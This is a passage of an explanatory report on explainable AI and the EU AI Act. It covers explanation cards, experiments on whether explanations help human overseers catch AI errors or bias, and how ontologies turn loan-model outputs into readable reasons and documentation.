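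Many different models often fit the same data equally well, which gives some reason for optimism because one of them may be simple. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of these models, and another training run might have produced one that works quite differently. The paper therefore fixes a list of concepts before training and forces every version of a language model to build its output from them. This should make explanations of different versions comparable, though someone still has to choose the list.

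Readable models also have limits. The bank would still have to explain a complex formula to the applicant in words. Even the simple loan formula doesn't show the loan officer's role, the reason for the threshold or the error for young borrowers.

### Explanation Cards

Explanation Cards are for firms that keep an opaque model and explain it with a post-hoc method. Günther and colleagues proposed them in October 2026 in response to their own theorems. The cards add the missing information about how the model behaves on nearby inputs.

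A card for a counterfactual gives the range within which the suggested change would still work, as in the German credit example of the applicant without savings. To find this range, the provider looks for limits l and u around the counterfactual such that the model approves every case between them. The card also shows whether similar applicants would get the same advice. In the German credit example, the same refusal and advice apply to similar applicants younger than 26.5. A counterfactual is provably informative if there is a stable range around either it or the applicant, and uninformative otherwise.

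In the paper's medical example, a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22, while a 53-year-old's has a value of zero. A doctor who concludes that the first patient's predicted risk would rise with age may be wrong, because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of all the other inputs. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rise while the predicted risk falls. The paper's card for SHAP therefore plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and adds two lines showing the largest and smallest change in the prediction when the model is given a different age for any of them. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the SHAP values to predict the effect of age.

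Nobody has yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings, and the paper leaves user studies to future work. Providers need a different card for each method and use. The German credit example uses a decision tree, and a program can read the stable ranges off its branches. Finding reliable ranges for a large neural network would be harder.

The provider still writes the card, so the conflict of interest remains, but an authority can test specific claims such as "any larger amount of savings would also work" more easily than a list of SHAP values. A card also leaves out the loan officer's role and the bank's reasons. Other researchers propose ontologies partly to connect such facts to the model's output.

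Sometimes the card will show that the stable range is tiny or that the SHAP values can't be related to the prediction. This protects the applicant from bad advice, but the bank still owes an explanation and must find another way to give it.

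## Do explanations help the people who must oversee the system?

In many experiments, explanations make people more willing to follow an AI system but no better at spotting its mistakes. Explanations help more when people can check them against their own evidence. This matters because the AI Act relies on human overseers to deal with risks that remain after a high-risk system has met the Act's other requirements.

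### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

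| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies | Knows that the score overstates the risk for applicants under 25, and notices if everyone suddenly scores 50 |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knows that people tend to accept a score without thinking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that one in five past borrowers with a score of 60 defaulted |
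| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can approve an applicant who scored 60 |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Can have the scoring halted |

Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the only psychological bias the Act names is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They also find that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it.

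The Act requires confirmation by a second person only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A bank can meet its separate duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law, but following those rules does not satisfy the duty to choose suitable overseers.

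The Omnibus left both articles unchanged but rewrote Article 4, which sets out the general duty to develop staff's knowledge of AI. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), companies no longer have to guarantee that any individual has a particular level of knowledge. The bank can't use this change to excuse an untrained loan officer, because Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent.

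### The assumption behind the duty

The Act doesn't explain how interpreting an output prevents harm, but the reasoning seems to be that overseers who can interpret an output will notice when it is wrong, override it and reach a better decision. Any of these steps can fail. A loan officer may understand exactly what a score of 60 means and still have no way of knowing that this applicant would repay. The officer may suspect a mistake but follow the score to avoid trouble with a manager, or may override a correct score out of prejudice.

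Because overseers can also overturn correct outputs, catching some errors is not enough. Let p be the share of the system's outputs that are right, a the share of right outputs that people follow, and r the share of wrong outputs that they correct. Then

share of final decisions that are right = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Human oversight raises accuracy above the system's own accuracy, p, only if r, the share of the system's errors that overseers correct, is greater than p(1 − a) / (1 − p), where a is the share of correct outputs they accept. Suppose overseers wrongly override one in ten correct outputs. If the system is right 60% of the time, they break even by correcting 15% of its errors. If it is right 90% of the time, they have to correct 90% of them. Oversight therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as systems improve. The formula counts all errors equally, but a law that protects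 fundamental rights may still accept some extra errors to prevent a few very harmful ones.

### More agreement and more confidence

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI. They could change their own answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

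Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left their confidence almost unchanged. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not raise accuracy, which was 48.8%. The sample was small, and people who had already settled on an answer may have paid little attention to the explanation.

A second experiment avoided that problem by showing the answer and the explanation together. It divided 100 people into five groups and used an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences among those four groups were not statistically significant, so the answer itself accounted for most of the gain. People who read the language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, while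 people who saw the probability the AI gave each option corrected 37.5%. With 20 people per group, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate without making them better overseers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who received written explanations followed the AI more often, which made their decisions more accurate because the AI was usually right. But they were no better at overriding it when it was wrong.

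In the same experiment, some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the overall advice more, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the two disagreed, seeing them did not change people's decisions. An overseer can therefore misread extra information about a system even if all of it is true.

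An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on the AI's predictions, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

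Reviews of many experiments give a mixed picture. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions brought no further improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, link explanations to larger gains. Their meta-analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI:

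| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

People gained more from working with an AI, compared with working alone, in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Those studies also differed from the others in their tasks and participants, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gain. People could also have gained by following a stronger AI more often, as in the used-car experiment. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

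The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, such as most credit-scoring systems. A 2024 meta-analysis by the same authors is closer to the loan example, since its 106 experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. It too found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses were in decision-making tasks. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both. A loan officer is therefore more likely to improve a decision by using information the model lacks than by second-guessing how it weighs the facts it has.

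### Explanations that people can check

The most favorable recent result for explanations comes from Cohen and colleagues' third experiment. Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI that was again right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Right AI answers they followed | Wrong AI answers they corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
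| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, though they still missed more than half of its errors. The size of the improvement in error correction needs confirming, because each group had only 20 people and the paper reports the same test statistic for error correction and overall accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake.

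The results of the two tasks probably differed partly because readers can check an argument about a written passage line by line. It is harder to match a verbal description to a visual pattern, and a heatmap shows where the AI looked without giving any reasoning to check. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim predicted their reliance better than the presence of an explanation did. But ease of checking is only part of the reason, because the experiments also used different AI models, and the experts' explanations were just as easy to check but helped much less.

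In the loan example, the officer can easily check for one kind of error. The screen shows that more time in the job would have changed the score, so the officer, like the applicant, knows to compare the recorded starting date with the employment contract. That takes a minute, much less time than assessing the applicant's risk from scratch.

The screen is much less useful when the recorded facts are right but the model misjudges the applicant, because no document in the file shows whether this person will repay. The officer can find the explanation plausible and become more confident in the score without having tested it. An unfaithful explanation makes this worse because it leads the officer to check a fact that had little to do with the score.

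### Overseeing a discriminatory system

Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights, and Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed in an earlier task. The task was adding up numbers for the jobs and repaying money in a game for the loans.

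The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to work with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to work with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both AIs came with LIME explanations, shown on screen as plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. Participants could see that the generic AI marked women down, and the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

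Professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. When deciding alone, they had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also influenced choices against Italians. People did not correct the bias even when they knew about it and saw it on the screen.

Yet the participants did not always follow the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Article 14 addresses the risk of relying on a system too much but not the risk of relying on it too little.

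Every participant who had an AI also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations increased or reduced the discrimination. It does show that professionals can have an interpretable output, a warning and the power to override, and still fail to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override, which may help explain the result. The bank could give its officers that guidance under Article 26.

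A smaller experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal expertise made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a graphic that warned of possible ethnic bias in the AI. Their decisions showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity with the warning than when they decided alone.

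The improvement over the same AI without the warning was marginal. The researchers had also balanced the recommendations, so following them could alone reduce bias. They generated the bias figures at random. Warnings about bias may change how people decide, but this experiment doesn't show that overseers can use an accurate explanation to correct a biased system.

### An intensive-care system under development

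Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, started from what users need. They studied a system meant to help intensive-care units decide which patients can move to another ward when beds run out. A neural network trained on patient data from 2017 to 2024 predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay and their risks of death and readmission, but it doesn't recommend whom to move.

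The team held a workshop with clinicians, interviewed them and followed one on rounds. It then compared the needs of each group with the Act's duties:

| Group | Role under the Act | What they need | Related duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | Provider | Reliability and performance | System requirements (Articles 9 to 15) |
| Hospital management | Deployer | Acceptance by clinicians, legal compliance | Suitable overseers (Article 26) |
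| Clinicians | Overseers | Interpretability, usability, appropriate reliance | Transparency and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) |
| Patients | Affected persons | Correct and fair decisions | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) |

The team chose SHAP for the clinicians and displayed the results as a heatmap of the five most influential measurements over the preceding hours. Red marks values that lengthened the predicted stay, and green marks values that shortened it.

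The comparison is useful because the Act contains little about the people who use a system, and a provider could copy the approach to find out what its own users need. But the system was still under development, two of the five authors work for the company building it, and the study did not test whether the heatmap improves decisions. The authors suggest that the heatmap could keep clinicians from relying on the system uncritically, an effect that many experiments have failed to find. They acknowledge that an explanation shows how the system reached a prediction but not whether the prediction is right.

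It could work better here than in a puzzle experiment, because a clinician who sees that a high oxygen reading shortened the predicted stay can check the reading at the bedside. Mishra and colleagues also cite research on medical imaging in which more detailed output helped less experienced users most, and this system is partly for assistant doctors who lack a senior colleague's judgment. Those doctors may also be the least able to tell when a prediction is wrong, so the hospital would need to test the heatmap with them in particular.

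### Designing and testing oversight

Providers can build the check into the screen. The loan software could show the recorded starting date and a link to the contract beside "new job", and ask the officer to confirm that the two match. It could also ask for the officer's own view before revealing the score. Designers call such obstacles cognitive forcing, and Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces over-reliance but takes users more effort. They suggest, but have not yet tested, showing an AI's separate assessments only when these conflict and telling users what the conflict means for how reliable the advice is.

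Another option is to have people review only the uncertain cases. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the visual puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its first choice was clearly ahead of its second, with people deciding the rest. If a bank did this, the clear cases would get no human review, so they would become solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The officers would also need to know how their overrides turned out. The bank can learn this for the loans it grants but not for the people it refuses, so an officer who wrongly turns applicants away may never find out.

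The firm can measure whether its explanations help before it sells the system. Suppose it gives loan officers 200 old applications, including 20 in which a wrong starting date turns an approval into a refusal. The numbers below are invented:

| What officers see | Errors caught, out of 20 | Correct decisions overturned, out of 180 | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 6 | 4 | 18 |
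| Score and a good explanation | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Score and a poor explanation | 10 | 14 | 24 |

With the poor explanation, officers catch more errors than with the score alone, but they also end up with more wrong decisions overall. A survey asking officers whether the explanation helped could easily miss this. The draft standard on human oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, but a test that measured only over-reliance would not count the 14 correct decisions that officers overturned.

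Some errors will persist no matter how the system is explained. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In a policy brief on the draft Act, the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. For the loan model, that would mean correcting the score for applicants under 25 instead of expecting each officer to remember that it is too low.

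## How can an ontology turn a model's output into an explanation?

An ontology connects a model's inputs to concepts that people already use, so that software can put a technical result into words. For the refused loan, an explainability method can identify the database field that records how long the applicant has held the same job. With an ontology, the bank's software can add that lenders treat a long time in one job as a sign of stable employment, and stable employment as a sign that someone can repay. The ontology cannot show whether that field led to the refusal, because that depends on the model.

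### What an ontology contains

An ontology is a formal description of a subject that a computer can process. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, illustrate its parts with a university:

- Classes are kinds of things, such as persons, researchers and professors.
- Relations connect things, such as "collaborates with" and "is supervised by".
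- Axioms are rules about classes and relations. One states that every researcher is a person with a PhD, and another that collaboration is mutual.
- Instances are individual things, such as the researcher Bob and the professor Mike.

A program called a reasoner uses the ontology's axioms to derive facts that nobody entered. If every professor is a researcher, every researcher has a PhD, and Mike is a professor, it infers that Mike has a PhD. It can also find contradictions. If supervision is defined as running in only one direction, it reports an error when the data list Mike and Bob as each other's supervisors.

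Developers write many ontologies in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which is based on description logics. These logics restrict what an axiom can express so that a reasoner can finish in a reasonable time. OWL treats missing information as unknown. If the bank's data contain no entry about arrears, a reasoner will not conclude that the applicant has none, so the bank has to enter "no arrears" as a fact.

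Three other resources resemble ontologies:

| Resource | What it contains | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary | Definitions for people to read | "Arrears: missed payments on earlier debts" |
| Taxonomy | A hierarchy of classes | A personal loan is a kind of loan |
| Knowledge graph | Facts about individual things and their connections | This applicant applied to this bank for this loan |
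| Ontology | Classes, relations and axioms | Every loan applicant is a person who has applied for a loan |

The terms "ontology", "taxonomy" and "knowledge graph" overlap in practice. An ontology usually has a taxonomy at its core, and a knowledge graph often takes its classes and relations from an ontology.

### Three roles in explainable AI

Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe three roles for ontologies in explainable AI. One is *reference modelling*, in which an ontology supplies a shared vocabulary for people who build explainable systems. The Explanation Ontology, for example, defines terms such as "user", "question" and "recommendation", so that different teams can describe and reuse explanations in the same way.

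In *common-sense reasoning*, an ontology adds background knowledge that a statistical analysis of the model lacks. Trepan Reloaded, an algorithm that extracts decision trees from opaque models, uses an ontology to choose which inputs appear in the tree. Other researchers connect concepts to a neural network's activations by training a small extra network for each concept, which estimates from those activations whether the concept is relevant to a case. This can be slow because there are many activations, and not every layer contains every concept. As with any probe, detecting a concept this way does not show that the main network uses it.

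In *knowledge refinement and complexity management*, software uses an ontology to make an explanation more general or more specific. In the paper's example, a model predicts an 89% risk of a heart attack. The explanation for the doctor includes the type of chest pain and a feature of the patient's heart trace. The explanation for the patient uses the phrase "high risk" and replaces both findings with "high blood pressure", because the example ontology defines high blood pressure as that combination.

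That definition is medically wrong, since doctors diagnose high blood pressure by measuring it. The error is harmless in an illustration, but in a hospital, a patient with normal blood pressure could receive this explanation, and nothing in its wording would show the mistake.

### From a database field to a reason

Suppose the firm's database stores the length of the applicant's job in a field called job_over_12m, where 0 means a year or less. The firm and the bank agree on a small ontology with four statements:

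1. The field job_over_12m records the length of the current job.
2. The length of the current job is an indicator of employment stability.
3. Employment stability is an indicator of capacity to repay.
4. An indicator of an indicator is itself an indicator.

A reasoner can infer from these statements that the length of the job is an indicator of capacity to repay. It cannot tell which input led to the refusal, so the software also needs an explainability method. A counterfactual search finds that a longer job would have led to approval. The software takes the field that changed, follows the links upwards and fills in a sentence template for each reader:

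| Reader | Generated reason |
|---|---|
| Applicant | We refused your application because you have been in your current job for a year or less. We treat a longer time in the same job as a sign of stable employment. |
| Loan officer | Score 60, limit 70. Deciding factor: employment stability (job held for a year or less). With a longer job, the score would be 90. Check the starting date against the employment contract. |
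| Auditor | job_over_12m = 0, arrears = 0, model version 1.3. Nearest approved case: job_over_12m = 1, score 90. Concepts: length of job, employment stability, capacity to repay (ontology version 2). The bank set the limit of 70. The loan officer followed the score. |

The last two facts in the auditor's version do not come from the model. An ontology can store them beside the score, but someone at the bank still has to enter them.

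Explaining the decision with the most general concept ("Your capacity to repay was too low") would be worse, even for a layperson. The applicant would not know which record to check, and would probably assume that the bank had looked at income and expenses, which the model does not use.

The "ontological unpacking" that Confalonieri and Guizzardi recommend would catch this problem. It means asking what would have to exist in the world for a statement to be true. For "this applicant lacks the capacity to repay" to be true, the applicant's income would have to be too small to cover their expenses and debts. The bank's software has no information about expenses or debts, so it should not generate the sentence.

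"Employment stability" is safer but can still mislead. The applicant's job may be new because they just left a series of temporary jobs for a permanent contract. Calling their employment unstable would then be false, so the letter only describes how the bank treats a longer time in a job.

### How Trepan Reloaded builds a tree

In the loan example, the ontology comes in after the explainability method has finished. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, instead used one while extracting a surrogate tree from an opaque model. Their algorithm, Trepan Reloaded, extends a 1990s algorithm called Trepan. It works as follows:

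1. The neural network labels the training examples, so that the tree learns to imitate the network.
2. At each branching point, the algorithm generates extra examples that meet the conditions leading there, and the network labels those too. Deep branches therefore don't run short of data.
3. For each input, the algorithm calculates the information gain, which is how much better a split on that input would separate approvals from refusals.
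4. It reduces the gain of inputs that correspond to specific concepts, and sets it to zero for inputs missing from the ontology.
5. It splits on the input with the highest remaining gain. It then continues until the groups are nearly uniform or the tree reaches a size limit.

The original Trepan has no step 4. Both versions measure how mixed a group S is by its entropy, where p(c) is the share of examples in class c:

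H(S) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The information gain of an input X is the fall in entropy after splitting S into groups Sⱼ, one for each value of X:

IG(X) = H(S) − Σ (|Sⱼ| / |S|) H(Sⱼ)

Trepan Reloaded then multiplies the gain by a weight:

IG′(X) = (1 − IC(X)) × IG(X), where IC(X) = 1 − log n(X) / log N

N is the number of concepts that can be formed from the ontology's axioms, and n(X) is the number of those that fall under X, including X itself and an empty concept with no instances. Information content (IC) is high for specific concepts. In the paper's small loan ontology, N is 13. The concept "loan applicant" has n = 2 and an IC of 0.73, so an input tied to it would keep only 27% of its gain.

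Gender has n = 4 because "male" and "female" fall under it, so it would keep 54%. It could be chosen for a split with just over half the gain of an input with no narrower concepts. The researchers chose this preference because they expected people to understand general concepts more easily. But n also depends on how finely the ontology's author has divided each concept. If someone added "single", "married", "divorced" and "widowed" under marital status, its n would be 6, and it would be chosen over gender at equal gain even though the network had not changed.

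In the invented loan model, this weighting would make little difference, because for the bank's decisions on the 10,800 test loans, the length of the job has a gain of 0.76 and the payment record 0.02. Leaving a concept out of the ontology would matter much more. Without a concept for employment, the gain for the length of the job would be zero, and the tree could split only on the payment record. Most borrowers qualify whether or not they have arrears, so this tree would predict approval for everyone. It would agree with the bank's decisions in 78% of cases and miss every refusal.

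### The user study

Confalonieri and colleagues trained one neural network on loan data and another on heart disease data, and wrote an ontology of just under 30 classes for each. From each network they extracted small, medium and large trees, with and without the ontology. Then 63 people answered questions about the trees online, 34 about loans and 29 about heart disease. They did not know which trees had been extracted with the ontology.

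In the classification task, they used a tree to decide a case. In the inspection task, they judged statements such as whether a woman's level of education could affect the outcome. In the "empowerment" task, they said what someone could do to change a refusal.

| Task | Measure | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Average time | 43 seconds | 24 seconds |
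| | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Average time | 28 seconds | 21 seconds |
| | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| | Average time | 117 seconds | 58 seconds |

All these differences were statistically significant. The trees made with the ontology were also slightly simpler in structure, but the advantage in the first two tasks remained after the researchers controlled for that. The empowerment result is the most relevant to a refused applicant, although a third of the answers were still wrong.

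The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Of these, 28 had a PhD and 47 already had some familiarity with decision trees, so refused applicants might do worse with either kind of tree. The study also used only one pair of trees for each size and subject, so the advantage could come from the particular inputs in those trees rather than from the use of general concepts.

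A more basic limit is that the correct answer to each question was whatever the tree showed, so someone could score 100% on a tree that misrepresented the network. The researchers checked for this separately by measuring fidelity, the share of cases in which a tree and the network give the same result. Using the ontology lowered fidelity only slightly, from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease.

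But two trees can match a network's results equally often and still explain them differently. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could not use either. In the small loan tree, the first split was on gender, which was more general in the ontology than being married or self-employed. An applicant who read that tree could conclude that gender influenced the network's results most.

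Confalonieri and colleagues note that gender may be an undesirable factor and suggest that such trees could help people find bias. The tree gives an authority a reason to investigate, because an input with no gain would never appear in it. But gender is at the top partly because of the ontology, so the authority would have to test the network itself to find out how much gender affected its decisions.

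No later user study appears to have repeated the experiment. *Concept Tree* (2019) had already described another variant of Trepan, which groups related variables under concepts, but did not test with users whether this grouping made the trees easier to understand. In 2023, Confalonieri and Guizzardi still listed evaluating explanations with people as an open challenge.

### Ontologies that describe explanations

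Some ontologies describe explanations themselves, to help developers decide which kind to offer to whom. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) presents one designed with medical decision support in mind. Its classes include the user, the user's question and situation, the system's recommendation, and the knowledge behind the explanation. It distinguishes nine types of explanation by the questions they answer. For example, a contrastive explanation answers "Why this output and not that one?", and a trace-based explanation answers "What steps did the system take?"

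An axiom specifies the components each type of explanation needs. A contrastive explanation needs the actual recommendation, an alternative, the facts that led to the actual recommendation, and the "foil", meaning the facts that would have led to the alternative. If the bank's developers entered the refusal, the possible approval, the new job and the longer-held job as these components, a reasoner would classify the result as contrastive. They could also consult the axiom before building anything to see what information their system would need to supply.

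A later paper with the same main title, *Explanation Ontology*, expanded the list to fifteen types and applied the ontology to data on real applications for home equity credit. It assigned a different question to each kind of user:

| User | Question | Method | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | What are the rules for credit approval? | Two rule-learning methods | Data |
| Loan officer | Who are some representative customers? | Protodash, which selects typical cases | Case-based |
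| Customer | Which factors, if present or absent, contribute most to approval? | CEM | Contrastive |

The research group behind the ontology publishes the files for this case and five others on Tetherless World's *Exemplar Use Cases* page, so anyone can rerun the classifications.

One of the new types, the responsibility explanation, answers questions such as whom to contact for a human review. But for this type, the ontology only requires the system's developer to be known. In the loan example, the developer is the software firm, while the applicant has to contact the bank. The bank would have to add a class for deployers to the ontology.

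The researchers tested the expanded ontology with competency questions, which are questions an ontology must be able to answer. For example, when asked which AI models can generate a trace-based explanation, it returned knowledge-based systems and decision trees. The researchers also asked two system designers from their own laboratory for comments. Earlier sessions with clinicians had informed the design, but no loan officers or customers took part in the evaluation. The evaluation therefore shows that developers can look up types of explanation, but not that the types in the table suit the people listed beside them.

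Another ontology, ASCENT, focuses more on the setting in which an organisation uses a system. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, who built a separate ontology called AIRO for documenting risks, describe ASCENT's three parts in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). The parts cover technical facts that affect how a system can be explained, the context of use, and the characteristics of the explanation measures.

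ASCENT also labels each task as high or low risk, depending on how serious the consequences are. A developer could use the label to require a more careful explanation for a loan refusal than for a film recommendation. The label does not determine whether a system is high-risk under the Act.

### Fluent wrong reasons

A reasoner draws only conclusions that follow from what people and programs have entered, but those entries may be false. Suppose the bank uses an opaque model that refuses an applicant because of the size of the loan, and LIME wrongly names home ownership as the main factor. If the ontology links home ownership to "financial security", the letter will say that the applicant lacks financial security. A loan officer might find "home ownership" odd at the top of a list of factors, but is less likely to question the finished sentence because it sounds like ordinary lending practice.

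The conditions in the expanded *Explanation Ontology* do not prevent this. An explanation can count as a "rationale", which gives the reasons for a decision, if it is based on the output of a local explanation method. The LIME result meets that condition whether or not it is faithful to the model.

An ontology can catch explanations that contradict recorded facts. If a method reported that arrears had lowered the applicant's score, a reasoner could reject the explanation because the record shows none. This check would miss a wrong reason that is also true of the applicant. For example, someone who doesn't own a home might be told that this lowered their score when it didn't.

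Software that uses an ontology can also make explanations more consistent, because it always maps the same field to the same concept and the same words. Grouping inputs under broader concepts can help further. If retraining shifts a model's reliance from income to savings, an explanation in terms of "financial resources" stays the same, but the applicant no longer learns which of the two to check. Grouping also doesn't remove all instability. The repeated SHAP runs on German credit data gave one applicant reasons as different as the loan amount and savings, which any sensible ontology would place under different concepts.

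Supporters of ontologies can cite a case in which one made explanations more faithful to the model. Confalonieri and colleagues describe Doctor XAI, a method for explaining a neural network that makes predictions from patients' medical histories. Like LIME, it needs artificial cases that resemble the real one, and it can use a medical ontology of diagnoses to create them. Its developers found that explanations made with the ontology could match the network's behaviour more closely than those made without it.

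An ontology can therefore improve faithfulness when it helps a method choose better cases to run the model on. Doctor XAI showed this improvement by comparing its explanations with the network's actual predictions. An ontology that only translates a finished result, as in the bank's letters, cannot correct that result.

### The cost, and whose concepts they are

Someone has to match every input of the model to a concept in the ontology, which Confalonieri and Guizzardi call one of the main challenges. A separate ontology for each data set fits best but can take too long to build. Developers can instead partly automate the matching of inputs to large general resources such as DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. People still have to supervise and adjust the matches, and Confalonieri and Guizzardi say there is no definitive blueprint for doing so.

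Making these links for the loan model's two inputs would take an afternoon. A model with hundreds of inputs would take much longer, and the firm would have to review the links whenever it changed the model. Adopting an existing ontology still leaves work to do. Developers who use the Explanation Ontology, for example, have to enter their own system's details with an editing tool. That ontology has 1,707 classes, 135 of them new and the rest from imported vocabularies. The ontology may also need explaining. Confalonieri and Guizzardi acknowledge that people do not automatically understand an ontology or a decision tree.

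The choice of concepts can also be disputed. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe ontologies as "sound and consensual models", but the people who agree on a bank's ontology will probably be lenders and software developers. They might decide that holding a job for over a year indicates stable employment. A seasonal worker who has returned to the same two employers every year for a decade has steady work but never meets that definition. The bank's letters would keep describing this worker as lacking a sign of stability, in terms the worker had no part in choosing.

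Confalonieri and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that any explanation people can understand has to draw on some explicit knowledge. Without an ontology, the bank's assumption about long jobs would still shape its letters, but it would be hidden in a template or a loan officer's habits. Once the assumption is a written axiom, others can find and challenge it if the bank lets them see it. The bank can also check it against its own records. If seasonal workers with regular employers repay as reliably as people in permanent jobs, the axiom is wrong for them, and the letter should mention only the length of the job.

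## How can ontologies carry the documentation the Act requires?

If a developer writes the facts in a technical file as statements built on an ontology, software can search the file, compare it with others and report missing items. A program could then confirm that the software firm has recorded test results for its loan model, but not that the results are correct or would satisfy an authority.

### Why text documents are hard to maintain

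If the firm retrains its model, the formula, test results, version number and instructions for use may all change, and each may appear in several documents. Suppliers, the firm, the bank and the authorities also hold different parts of the information and have to exchange them. Neumaier, Dam and Kovac (2026) observe in *AIDOC-AP* that most documentation of AI systems is unstructured text, which makes automatic checks and comparisons between systems difficult.

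Differences in vocabulary add to the work. *Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain* (Sabaliauskaite, Paskauskas and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU digital laws define ideas such as risk, accountability and transparency differently. Technical standards have their own definitions. In one ISO report on trustworthy AI, an "AI user" is anyone who interacts with a system, such as the loan officer, while in the 2021 proposal for the Act, "user" meant the organisation, such as the bank.

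### AIRO and VAIR

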